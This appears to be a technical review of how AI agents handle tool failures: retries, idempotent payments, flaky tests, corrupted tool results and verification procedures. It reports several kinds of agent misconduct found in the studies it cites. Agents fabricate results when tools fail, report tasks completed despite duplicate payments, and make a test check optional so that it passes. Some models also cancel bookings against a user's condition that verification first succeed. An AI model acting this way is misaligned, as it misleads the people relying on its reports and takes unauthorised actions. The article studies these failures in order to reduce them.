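Among models without special training, GLM-5.3-Flash did best, giving the right label in 87% of cases, while Gemma 4 was right in 22% at its highest reasoning setting. More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 60% to 50% when it reasoned for longer.

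Zhao and colleagues then trained two small Qwen3 models as judges. The models first learned to imitate a larger model's judgements, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct verdict. The 4-billion-parameter version improved from 38% to 84%, and the 8-billion-parameter version from 42% to 83%. On the independence check alone, they reached F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.90. (F1 combines how many of a model's verdicts are right with how many cases it misses, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers give separate scores for this check only for models they trained, so it isn't clear how much the training improved this skill.

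They also used the smaller trained judge to reward an agent for writing better-grounded answers from fixed search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not supply the reward, scored the agent's answers to 512 questions before and after training. The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Basic citation improved most, with the number of answers that failed the first check falling from 186 to 20.

The improvement in independence was smaller. Among answers that reached the third check, the failure rate fell from 43% before training to 35% after it. The number of failures rose from 123 to 172, but only because many more answers reached the check. The agent could not search again, so it could only choose better among the documents it had. If all the documents that support a claim share one origin, no honest answer based on them can pass.

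### Independent of whom?

*GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses "independent" in a different sense. It studies product rankings in which a language model ranks descriptions written by sellers, and it grades evidence by its distance from the seller. The grades are 0 for a seller's bare assertion, 1 for a public record of the seller's own listing, 2 for sponsored or affiliated material, 3 for buyers' reviews, and 4 for a check against a certification register. Evidence graded 3 or higher counts as independent.

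This grade measures whether a source has a reason to flatter the product, not whether two sources share an origin. Two buyers' reviews would both get a 3 even if one copied the other. An agent therefore has to trace origins separately to count them, and can then use the grade to help judge each one.

People can apply the scale fairly consistently. Two annotators graded the sources for 370 product claims, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Automatic judges did much worse on the related task of deciding whether the supplied evidence supported each claim, using five labels that included support from an independent source. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.44, below the minimum of 0.60 that Xia and colleagues had set in advance. The judges' main error was accepting unsupported claims.

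Two of these judges belonged to the same model family, so Xia and colleagues caution that agreement between them is not independent evidence. The same caution applies to an agent that uses two related models to judge whether its sources are independent.

### Keeping the record when the context fills up

Tracing is useful only if the agent remembers the result. An agent on a long task eventually fills its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. It then summarises the text so far, discards the original and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examines this step in popular coding agents and notes that the summary format has no field for where information came from. A note taken from a document can therefore read exactly like one the user gave.

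Summarising can undo the grouping of sources by origin. Suppose the pharmacy agent has traced its three documents to one message, but its summary keeps only "three official and trade sources give 30 November 2024". Later steps will treat the date as well supported. The agent may also find Numark's page again, fail to recognise it, and count it as a fourth source. Once the original text is gone, the agent can correct these errors only by repeating the search.

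To prevent this, the agent needs a record for each observation that it can carry through every summary unchanged. The record for Numark's page might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Batch 17231510A expires on 30 November 2024 |
| Supporting passage | The row for this batch in the page's table |
| Source | Numark's repost, with its address |
| Retrieval | Search tool, query, and time of the call |
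| Immediate source | MHRA's notice of 3 October 2024 |
| Origin | Glenmark's message to the MHRA |
| Basis for the origin | Inferred; the agent has not seen the message |
| Conflicting observations | Boxes on the shelf, 31 December 2024 |

The agent should record the time of each call so that it can recognise an old copy after a correction. It should also record how it knows the origin, so that a guess isn't treated as an established fact after two or three summaries. If it can't find an origin, it should enter "unknown" instead of leaving the field out.

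Each origin also needs a fixed identifier that appears in every record that depends on it. A summary can then combine the records as "three documents, one origin" without losing the link between them. If Glenmark's message is later corrected, the agent can find every conclusion that relied on it. The program that runs the agent should store these records outside the text that the model summarises, since a model asked to be brief may well drop them.

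### What tracing cannot show

Bara's warning that records of origin have gaps also applies to tracing. Even sources with separate origins may share an error, for example when two laboratories use the same faulty method or two surveys recruit from the same unrepresentative online panel.

A shared source may also leave no trace. Two reporters can rely on the same official, who asks not to be named, and each article will look like original reporting. In the recall, the agent could not tell from the documents or the packaging whether the information on the boxes and in Glenmark's message came from the same production database, so it would have to ask the company.

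The number of groups an agent finds is therefore usually an upper limit on the number of independent sources among those it could trace. Comparing the sources' past mistakes can sometimes lower that limit. If two datasets overlap on thousands of other facts and share rare errors there, the agent should doubt their independence, whether the cause is copying or a common instrument. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* describes later work that looks for general correlations between sources instead of assuming that one copied another. If two new measurements have no such history, the agent would need to read how each was made.

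## When does repeating the same tool call help?

Repeating a tool call takes only one more call, whereas tracing a claim to its origin can take many searches. What the agent gains depends on the conditions the second call encounters.

| What an identical call meets | Example | What repeating it does |
|---|---|---|
| A transient fault | The recall database times out under heavy load | May clear the fault, especially after a wait |
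| A persistent fault | The database requires a login that the agent doesn't have | Brings back the same error |
| Random variation in a correct tool | A tool measures how long a program takes to run | Shows the spread, and averaging reduces it |
| A silent error that recurs | An outdated index returns the wrong expiry date | Returns the same wrong date |

An agent can mistake random variation for a fault. Two correct measurements of a program's running time will differ slightly. If the errors are unrelated from run to run, averaging four runs halves the typical error, and averaging sixteen halves it again. The agent should choose the number of runs in advance and use them all, because repeating a measurement until it looks right biases the result toward what the agent expected. Search results also vary between identical queries, so a page that appears only in the first list isn't necessarily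 wrong.

If a tool makes the same error on every call but reports success, the agent has no reason to repeat the call. Even if it did, a matching second result would not be further evidence that the first was correct.

### How many failures do retries remove?

Suppose 30% of calls to a tool fail. If failures are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that 10 of those 30 percentage points come from a persistent fault, such as records that the agent has no permission to read. These calls fail on every try. The other 90% of calls account for the remaining 20 points, so each try at one of them fails about 22% of the time. All three tries fail for 1.1% of these calls, or 1.0% of all calls. Adding the persistent failures, 11.0% of calls still fail after three tries, and more tries can't bring that below 10%.

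| Tries so far, all failed | Calls still failing if all failures are independent | Calls still failing with the persistent fault | Chance that this fault is persistent | Chance that the next try works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 33% | 52% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% | 69% | 24% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% | 91% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% | 98% | 2% |

The last two columns apply to the tool with the persistent fault. Each failure makes a persistent fault more likely, so the case for another try weakens quickly. If all failures were independent, the next try would work 70% of the time no matter how many had failed before it. A developer who knows only that 30% of first calls fail can't tell which situation applies, but can find out by recording how often second tries succeed.

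Most of the tool failures that developers report are permanent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads about tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the 13,824 failures whose duration the model could classify, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent (coming and going in bursts) and 0.75% were transient. Agents will encounter a larger share of transient faults, because few people report a timeout that has already gone away.

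Even purely random tool failures can lower an agent's scores on a long task. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) has agents fill the gaps in timetables and similar grids, using tools to look up candidates and check the rules. One test randomly rejected 10% or 30% of the tool calls that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, made while planning course timetables. The model's scores fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, especially on tasks with many gaps or many misleading candidates.

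Retrying works well when a tool rejects calls at random, but longer tasks need more tries per call. The model averaged 156 steps per task across the benchmark when every tool worked. If each step is one call and 30% of calls fail, an agent that allows three tries per call will have about four calls per task that fail every time. The chance that all 156 calls eventually succeed is 1.4% with three tries per call and 97% with seven. The test measured final scores, so it doesn't show whether the model retried too little or lost track of its plan after an error.

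### Waiting between tries, and stopping

These calculations assume that a second try has the same chance of success as the first. But a server that is too busy to answer is probably still too busy a tenth of a second later, and many agents retrying at once add to the load. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the agent doubles its wait after each failure. *EffGen* (2026), which describes software for running agents on small language models, also adds a random amount to the wait, called jitter, so that agents that failed at the same moment don't all retry at once.

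For transient errors from model providers, EffGen defaults to three retries, with a base delay of one second and a maximum wait of 30 seconds. Its formula gives waits of 2, 4 and 8 seconds before jitter, so the agent stops retrying in less than half a minute. Outlasting a one-minute outage would take two more waits, of 16 and 30 seconds. If the service's response includes a wait time, as many do when a client exceeds its rate limit, the agent should use that instead.

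An agent should not repeat an identical call when the error shows that it will fail again. If a permission is missing, it will still be missing on the next try, and if a parameter has been renamed, the agent needs to correct the request. Other errors are ambiguous, such as "Service unavailable", which can mean a brief overload or a day-long outage. The agent then has to judge from the number of failed tries when to stop retrying and either look for another method or report the problem.

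Allowing more calls doesn't help an agent that has no other way to complete the task. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested three scripted agents, which contain no language model, on 1,000 tasks with deliberate faults. The two that could repair their calls recovered from about half of the timeouts. No agent completed any task with an authorisation or rate-limit fault. Overall, each completed 25% of the tasks, whether the limit was 4 calls or 32.

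### What a flaky test shows

Software developers have long had to decide what it means when a failed test passes on a retry. A test runs some code and checks the result, and a flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem at Uber. Developers can't tell from a failure whether it is a bug or a false alarm, and many companies hold back new code until every failure is resolved. Rerunning the test is tempting because a pass lets the work continue.

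One of Uber's tests checks that a program calls a function named UpdateInfo. The program starts this function in the background, and the test sometimes finishes before the function has run, especially on a busy machine. On a rerun, the function may finish in time for the test to pass.

If a failed test passes on a rerun, that rules out a bug that would always make the test fail, but not one that appears only occasionally, for instance when two parts of a program run in an unusual order. Suppose 5% of a coding agent's edits introduce a bug that makes a test fail half the time, and the test fails on 2% of runs even when the code is fine. After an edit, one failure raises the chance of a bug from 5% to 57%, and a pass on the rerun lowers it only to 40%. An agent that considered only the pass would put the chance at 2.6%.

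Passing a few reruns doesn't show that a test is reliable, because a test that fails 10% of the time will pass three times in a row 73% of the time. FlakyGuard, which uses language models to repair flaky tests, runs each test 1,000 times by default to reproduce the failure, then requires the repaired test to pass the same number of runs. A test that still failed 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. If a test never fails when run alone, FlakyGuard reruns the whole group it belongs to, since another test may be interfering with it.

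A bad repair can also pass the reruns. When Li and colleagues gave a model the UpdateInfo test without the program it tests, the model made the call to UpdateInfo optional. The test stopped being flaky but could no longer detect a missing call, which was its purpose. The proper repair made the test wait for the function to finish. Over six months at Uber, developers accepted only 51.8% of FlakyGuard's repairs, although every repair had passed the reruns.

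A coding agent that sees a test fail and then pass on a rerun should report both results, not just the pass. It can then run the test many times on the code from before and after its edit. If the old code fails about as often as the new code, the edit is probably not to blame. If the old code passes 100 runs out of 100 and the new code passes 90, the edit probably introduced the problem or exposed an existing one. If the agent can't find the cause, it should report how many runs failed and leave the test as strict as it was.

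### Do agents retry when they should?

Agents often give up on a call that a retry would have fixed. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open models three kinds of error. The right response was to repeat the call after a transient error, correct it after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one. When the error appeared in the tool's reply, as it usually does, five of the first six models tested repeated the call after at most 37% of transient errors, and one of those five never did.

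The researchers then removed the failed call from the context and restated the error as a note in the user's message. With this change, the same five models responded correctly to transient and fixable errors almost every time. Adding a sentence that told the model what to do also helped most models, but that version didn't test whether a model could work out the right response by itself.

With some models this treatment caused the opposite problem. Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors, but that fell to 2% when the researchers removed the failed call and added the note to the earlier message. When they instead kept the failed call and put the note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

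Woo and colleagues built this last version into the software that runs the model, with rules to recognise each kind of error. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it raised the success rate on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Its advice was right for only 29.8% of these errors. A program given the exact type of each fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, which suggests that tools should label their errors as temporary or permanent. The rule-based version made no measurable difference on Kraishan's benchmark, where agents also had the opposite habit. Depending on the setup, as many as 22.2% of trials included at least three consecutive calls to one tool.

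An agent that can't get a result may also make one up. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They planned one type of fault for each of 2,100 runs and left another way to complete every task. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported result, and as an honest failure if it gave no result. Of the answers, 45.6% were correct and 17.3% were fabricated. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

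| Fault | What an identical retry meets | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | Incomplete data again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | The same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | The same error | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Success half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Success half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
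| Login required | The same error | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | The same error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | The same error | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Success half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Two retries would have cleared three-quarters of the timeouts, network errors and database locks. Yet the agents answered correctly in only 55 to 60% of runs with these errors, about as often as when a file was missing or a program failed, which no retry could fix. Some of the wrong answers may have been unrelated to the fault, since weak models also make mistakes when every tool works.

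Partial results led to the most fabrication because they looked complete. One agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, and in this experiment a repeat would have returned bad data anyway.

Among runs with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated 20.7% of their answers, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. This doesn't show that retrying makes an agent more honest, because the first group includes the runs with partial data, in which no call visibly failed. When a tool denied access, agents fabricated 11 to 15% of the time, however often they retried.

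Kaynar and colleagues also had a stronger model monitor each agent and correct it. Its instructions were to retry a transient failure once or twice, never to retry a denial, to look up the right name of a missing file, and to treat partial or malformed data as unavailable after one retry. Correct answers rose to 56.3% and fabrication fell to 10.8%. The monitor also checked final answers against what the tools had returned, so it isn't clear how much the retry rules contributed. Fabrication on partial results fell only to 32.1%, mainly because the monitor stepped in only after an error message.

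### When a retry does something twice

This advice on retries suits calls that only read information. Woo and colleagues warn against telling a model to retry calls that change something outside the agent, such as payments. Suppose the pharmacy's agent tries to pay a wholesaler £400 and the call times out. The agent sees the same timeout whether the request never arrived, the payment went through but the reply was lost, or the bank is still processing the payment.

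A call is idempotent if making it twice has the same effect as making it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but paying £400 or sending an email is not. A service can make a payment safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with the first request and every retry. If the service has already received the key, it returns the original outcome instead of paying again.

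*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes the consequences of each choice after a timeout, using tasks such as filing a bug report. For a payment, the outcomes would be as follows.

| What the agent does next | First request never ran | First request is still running | First request worked, but the record doesn't show it yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | One payment | One payment | One payment |
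| Retries with a new key or none | One payment | Two payments | Two payments |
| Doesn't retry | No payment | One payment | One payment |

Under their rule, a retry is justified only if a valid key protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the first request has ended without effect and can't take effect later. They count any other retry as unsupported, even if it happens to produce only one payment.

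Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose a procedure called verify-before-retry:

1. Before the call, define what must be true afterwards. For an invoice, the record must exist and show the right number and amount.
2. Make the call with an idempotency key.
3. If the service confirms success or a definite failure, stop.
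4. If the outcome is unclear, wait, then read the record.
5. If the change is there, stop. If it is missing, repeat the call with the same key. If the record is inconclusive, wait and check again.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, report failure.

After the last round, an agent would do better to report that the outcome is unknown, because a person who reads "failed" may well pay the invoice again.

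They tested the procedure on simulated tools with a single model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task the agent created and activated a customer record and sent one welcome message, and in the other it recorded an invoice. Each agent could retry a call once. The comparison agent was told to retry after an error without checking and to leave out the keys. Each combination of task, method and fault level had 25 runs, for 300 in all. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the request was sent, and 25% of changes were slow to appear in the record.

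| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, blind retry | Runs with duplicates, verify-before-retry | Success, blind retry | Success, verify-before-retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

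Duplicates fell in every row, although the reductions at the low and medium levels of the customer task narrowly missed statistical significance. The comparison also overstates the procedure's benefit, since an agent without those instructions might have checked on its own. On the invoice task, an agent could succeed and still create duplicates, so measuring only success would have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

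A separate experiment on the customer task suggests that most of the benefit came from the check. Blind retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%. An agent that checked and then retried succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%, which Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues treat as comparable to checking alone.

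Checking whether a payment went through before resending it cannot always prevent a double payment. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases. In the first, the bank never received the request, so an agent that guarantees the payment will complete must eventually resend it, say within ten minutes. In the second, the original request is still on its way and will take longer than that to arrive. Until it does, the agent sees the same timeout and no payment on record, so it resends the request and the pharmacy pays twice. Waiting longer prevents this only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Giving both requests the same key prevents it however long the delay, because the bank acts on only one of them.

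Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs, but they produced duplicates in 56% of runs when the first request was still in transit. When the surrounding software retried automatically without telling the agent, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Offering a key on every call that changes something reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, because the agents used the keys in 98% of runs.

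Some models can still pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. It retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. A developer can avoid the problem by having the surrounding software attach the key. In Li's tests, where keys were available on every such call, this brought the share of runs with no missing or duplicate actions to 99%.

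The agent's own report is a poor way to find duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, Li's agents reported the task as completed. The pharmacy would have to check its bank statement for a second £400 payment.

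## When does a different tool or a second attempt catch a silent error?

A different tool or a second attempt can catch a silent error only if it brings back evidence that the error did not affect. Suppose an agent queries a sales tool for the store with the highest revenue, and the tool returns Store A with $450,000. The amount is right, but it belongs to Store B. If the agent only considers whether the answer is plausible, it will accept it, because $450,000 is a reasonable figure and Store A exists. If the agent rereads the rows of the sales table, it will find $450,000 next to Store B.

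Rereading works here because the mistake arose after the tool had read the table. If a clerk had entered the sales under the wrong store, the rows would contain the same mistake, and the agent would need a separate record, such as the stores' bank deposits.

The example comes from Tao and Yin, whose ToxicBench benchmark tests agents that analyse data. In *Tools Fail*, Sun and colleagues had already studied silent errors with a faulty calculator and with planning tasks for embodied agents such as robots.

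### What corrupted results do to data agents

In ToxicBench, a program between the agent and its tools lets each tool run normally, then changes the result before the agent sees it. The call is still marked as successful, and the source table is unchanged, so the correct answer remains available. Some changes affect a number, for example by scaling a total. Others change only what the numbers refer to, by swapping two stores or supplying an outdated description of a column.

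Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with an OpenAI model in three agent frameworks, software that passes calls and results between a model and its tools.

| Framework | Success with clean results | Success with corrupted results | Wrong answer accepted without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% |

Corruption lowered success by 26 to 39 percentage points. This drop understates the harm to an agent that receives a wrong result, because in 14 to 26% of runs the agent made no call that the program could alter. The last column covers only runs in which the agent received a corrupted result.

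Other models had the same weakness. On a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks, average success fell from 99% to 49% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 86% to 53% for Qwen3.6-35B, and from 99% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Agents also checked some kinds of result more often than others. They made a new check in 67% of the runs where they received an outdated column description, but in only 21% of those where they received a scaled total. A total looks finished, whereas a description may send the agent to the table anyway. (The tasks differed too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the error.)

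### Starting again or checking the first answer

Tao and Yin used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare a single attempt with three methods that use two attempts and keep the second answer. In a plain second attempt, the agent starts the same question again without seeing its first answer. In the verification method, it receives the first answer as an untrusted claim and must check it against the source data. The checklist method adds a list of things to check in both attempts, such as units, filters, denominators and which item each value belongs to.

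| Method | Success with a corrupted result | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 16.9 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 100% | 35.9 seconds |
| Instruction to verify the first answer | 90% | 33.6 seconds |
| Verification checklist | 97% | 39.8 seconds |

The plain second attempt did so well because the program corrupted only one result per task. If the first attempt received that result, every call in the second returned clean data, so the agent could get the right answer without suspecting an error. The corruption behaved like a transient fault, except that the corrupted call reported success.

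The extra attempt mainly helped with numerical tasks, which accounted for 11 of the 13 failures when the agent had one attempt. The agent had checked corrupted results only 3% of the time on those tasks. It had already checked them 76% of the time on tasks about labels and meanings, so a second attempt had less to correct there.

The low score for the verification instruction is less certain. Two people rescored 200 runs and found that the scoring program had missed eight correct answers, six of them from runs with this instruction. On the 20 tasks they used to compare methods, they scored the verification instruction and the plain second attempt at 100%, the checklist at 95% and the single attempt at 80%. So there is some evidence that two attempts beat one when the corruption occurs once, but little evidence that checking the first answer works worse than starting again.

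A second attempt gave no advantage in a later test with a corrected version of the corrupting program, because a single attempt solved all 16 tasks. Tao and Yin had chosen half of those tasks because the old program had handled them badly, so the set doesn't represent the whole benchmark.

Each two-attempt method took about twice as long as one attempt. The researchers could not obtain the number of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), so the times are only a rough guide to cost.

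### When the new evidence is wrong too

Tao and Yin ran another experiment, with Claude Haiku 4.5, to separate the effect of a new attempt from the effect of clean evidence. It used 24 questions about three public tables on penguins, cars and bicycle hire, the largest with 17,379 rows. The tool gave each answer in three forms, for example as a plain number and with commas. The agent still answered 20 questions correctly when the program changed only one form, but got every one wrong when the program changed all three.

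The researchers then tried to correct each of the 24 wrong answers twice by review and twice by retry. A review began with the full record of the failed attempt, while a retry began with only the question. Both received a fresh result from the same tool, either clean or corrupted in the same way as before.

| Fresh result | Correct reviews | Correct retries |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 47 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
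| Corrupted | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

All but one review or retry succeeded when the evidence was clean, but neither method helped when the evidence was corrupted. In the one failure with clean evidence, the agent kept requesting pages of raw data until it ran out of calls.

The agents could still have found the right answers, because the program corrupted only the calculation that each question asked for. It left the raw rows and other calculations alone, so an agent could have checked an average by requesting the sum and the count. The instructions also warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate. Yet no agent tried another query after receiving a corrupted fresh result, which matched the earlier wrong number because the same fault had produced both. Agents did try another query in 10 of the 48 reviews where the fresh result was clean and therefore contradicted the earlier one.

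The experiment shows that an agent can receive a second result and an explicit warning and still not look for evidence elsewhere. It doesn't measure how often agents would decide to check on their own, since the researchers supplied the second result automatically.

Tao and Yin also let the corruption recur during ordinary two-attempt runs, with a 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance at each call the program could alter. They used 131 tasks, including 13 that required the agent to find or combine several tables. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant new check and still gave the corrupted answer. In 78 of those runs, every such check returned corrupted evidence. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but the scoring program could confirm that the check contained the correct answer in only one of them. Most of these failures therefore came from bad evidence, and they don't show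 that agents often reject good evidence.

At a probability of 100%, agents that received a corrupted result made a new check at least 90% of the time, whatever the task and method. Depending on the method, they still gave the corrupted answer in 11 to 27% of runs on numerical tasks, 3 to 12% on tasks about labels and meanings, and 8 to 38% on tasks with several tables. A developer who measured only how often agents check would have missed these failures.

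Rereading the raw data is a weaker check on tasks that combine tables. The researchers tested this using a fixed script with no language model. The script found the right answer in the raw data for every single-table task they could test, even when the corruption recurred. On multi-table tasks, it did so in only 2 of 11 cases, because the program also corrupted what the script read back.

The tables in the main tests had at most 12 rows, and the researchers invented both the data and the errors. An agent can reread 12 rows directly, but it would have to query a table with millions of rows, and the query could be wrong too. Real errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the invented ones. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed data agent will be misled.

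### Looking for evidence against an action

The agents in the public-table experiment had other queries available but did not use them. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, propose a procedure that makes an agent look further. It applies whenever the agent is about to change something, such as a record or an order:

1. The agent drafts the action but doesn't run it.
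2. It states what the action should achieve.
3. It lists up to five specific ways in which that could turn out to be false, before it looks anything up.
4. It tests each suspicion against earlier observations or with new calls that only read information, then marks it as confirmed, dismissed or unsettled.
5. If it confirms a suspicion, it redrafts the action. Otherwise it goes ahead.

Their example is an agent that must split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It can confirm the total and the guest list on the invitation and still charge somebody who cancelled by message. Both facts support the charge but could not reveal the mistake. If the agent suspects someone on the list did not come, it has a reason to read the messages.

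The instructions list five kinds of suspicion. The examples in the table apply them to a pharmacy agent about to mark a recalled batch as quarantined.

| Kind of suspicion | Example |
|---|---|
| The action affects the wrong thing | The stock record is for tablets of another strength |
| It covers only part of what the task names | Another branch also holds boxes from the batch |
| It uses the wrong value or operation | The call marks the boxes as destroyed |
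| Something already in the system changes the outcome | A colleague has moved some of the boxes |
| It leaves out something the user asked for | The user also wanted a return label |

Oh and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. On its harder set of 417 tasks, an agent built on the open model Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% without verification and 84.7% with the procedure. ACCORD, a rival method that looks for evidence that an action's requirements hold, completed 63.5%. Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD from its description because its code was not public. ACCORD's developers reported 69.8%, still about 15 points below the new procedure.

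The procedure also raised success on WebShop, a simulated online store, from 38.1% to 50.8%. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the agent already succeeded 98.8% of the time, and the gain of 0.7 points was within the variation between runs.

To find out which part of the procedure mattered, the researchers varied the question the agent asked and whether it wrote down its answers before testing them. The figures are for the harder AppWorld set, with the model's extended reasoning turned off.

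| Question the agent asks | Answers written down first | Answers formed while testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong helped only when the agent listed its suspicions before testing any of them. Oh and colleagues argue that an agent that tests each doubt as it raises it tends to raise only those it expects to settle easily. With a fixed list, it has to reach a verdict on every item, including those that are hard to settle.

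The procedure also led agents to look in more places. In 53.1% of the tasks that failed under ACCORD, the checks never read from the app that contained the mistake, compared with 11.3% under the new procedure. With the new procedure, the agent objected before the action that ended the task in 20.7% of the tasks that went on to fail and 2.9% of those that succeeded. Under ACCORD, objections were slightly more common in the tasks that succeeded.

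On three of the four models tested, the agent with verification completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the one without, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. On the fourth and strongest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, completion rose only from 77.5% to 83.5%.

The experiments did not corrupt any tool results, so they mainly show that the procedure catches an agent's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong record or missing part of the request. The procedure might help with silent errors by sending the agent to another app, but an agent that tested a suspicion through the same faulty tool would get the same wrong answer. The software also ran an agent's fourth draft even if the agent had confirmed a suspicion about it. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but for a payment the agent should stop and ask.

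### Checks that answer a different question

A tool with "verify" in its name may check much less than the agent needs. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that had to compare a person's heart-rate peaks with location and symptom records. Two location entries placed the person about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which is impossible on foot. The agent's tool for verifying the evidence checked only whether the times matched.

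None of the models Liu and colleagues examined raised the problem. Gemini 3 Flash called the tool and reported that the timestamps were verified and aligned, which was true but had no bearing on the distance. Other models suggested that the person was probably travelling. Liu and colleagues treat this as an excuse, although a car journey would explain the distance. Still, the tool's approval gave an agent no evidence either way. Before relying on such a result, an agent should read what the tool takes as input and what it compares.

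A check can also reject something that is correct. In another of their tasks, an agent had to verify a traveller before cancelling a booking. The user had given the public booking reference, but the tool needed the reservation's internal number. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 entered the public reference and gave up when the tool returned "Traveler not found", which showed only that it had no traveller under that input. Ten other models got it right. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, looked up the internal number first.

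When a required check fails, some agents substitute another. In a third task, the user said not to cancel a trip unless the traveller's verification succeeded, but the verification tool returned only errors. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tried it several times and then stopped. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the errors and cancelled anyway, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never called the tool. Claude Opus 4.7 read the user's account instead, took that as verification, and cancelled. The account was real evidence from a different tool, but judging by its name, the required tool probably also covered travel details and prices, which an account record may not confirm.

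Liu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate kinds of failure, not to measure how common each one is. A broader measurement used tasks in which the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's result, such as a failed call, conflicting records or a new risk. Seventeen models failed to stop properly in 37.4% of these runs. In 74% of the failures, the agent had already received the result that should have stopped it.

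### Why separate tools can fail together

To deal with a similar problem in critical software, some engineers in the 1970s and 1980s proposed writing several versions of a program separately and taking a vote among their outputs. They hoped the versions would fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in a 1986 experiment at two American universities. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a program from the same specification for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran all the programs on a million test inputs. Most of the programs rarely failed, but when one did, others failed on the same input far more often than if their errors had been independent.

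Having different people write each program is not enough to make the errors independent. The programmers had not copied one another, but they were solving the same problem, and some parts of it were easy to get wrong in the same way. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons agree in exact arithmetic, but they could differ at the limited precision that the specification required.

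An agent's tools often have much more in common than those programs did. A database query and a Python script may read the same sales table, and two analysis tools may use the same library to interpret dates. Tao and Yin distinguish three ways a check can be independent: it can avoid copying the corrupted result, obtain evidence through a new action, or draw on a different underlying source. They counted a check in ToxicBench if it met the first two conditions. None of the 133 tasks in the original benchmark offered a different underlying source, so no check in those tests could have exposed an error in the tables themselves.

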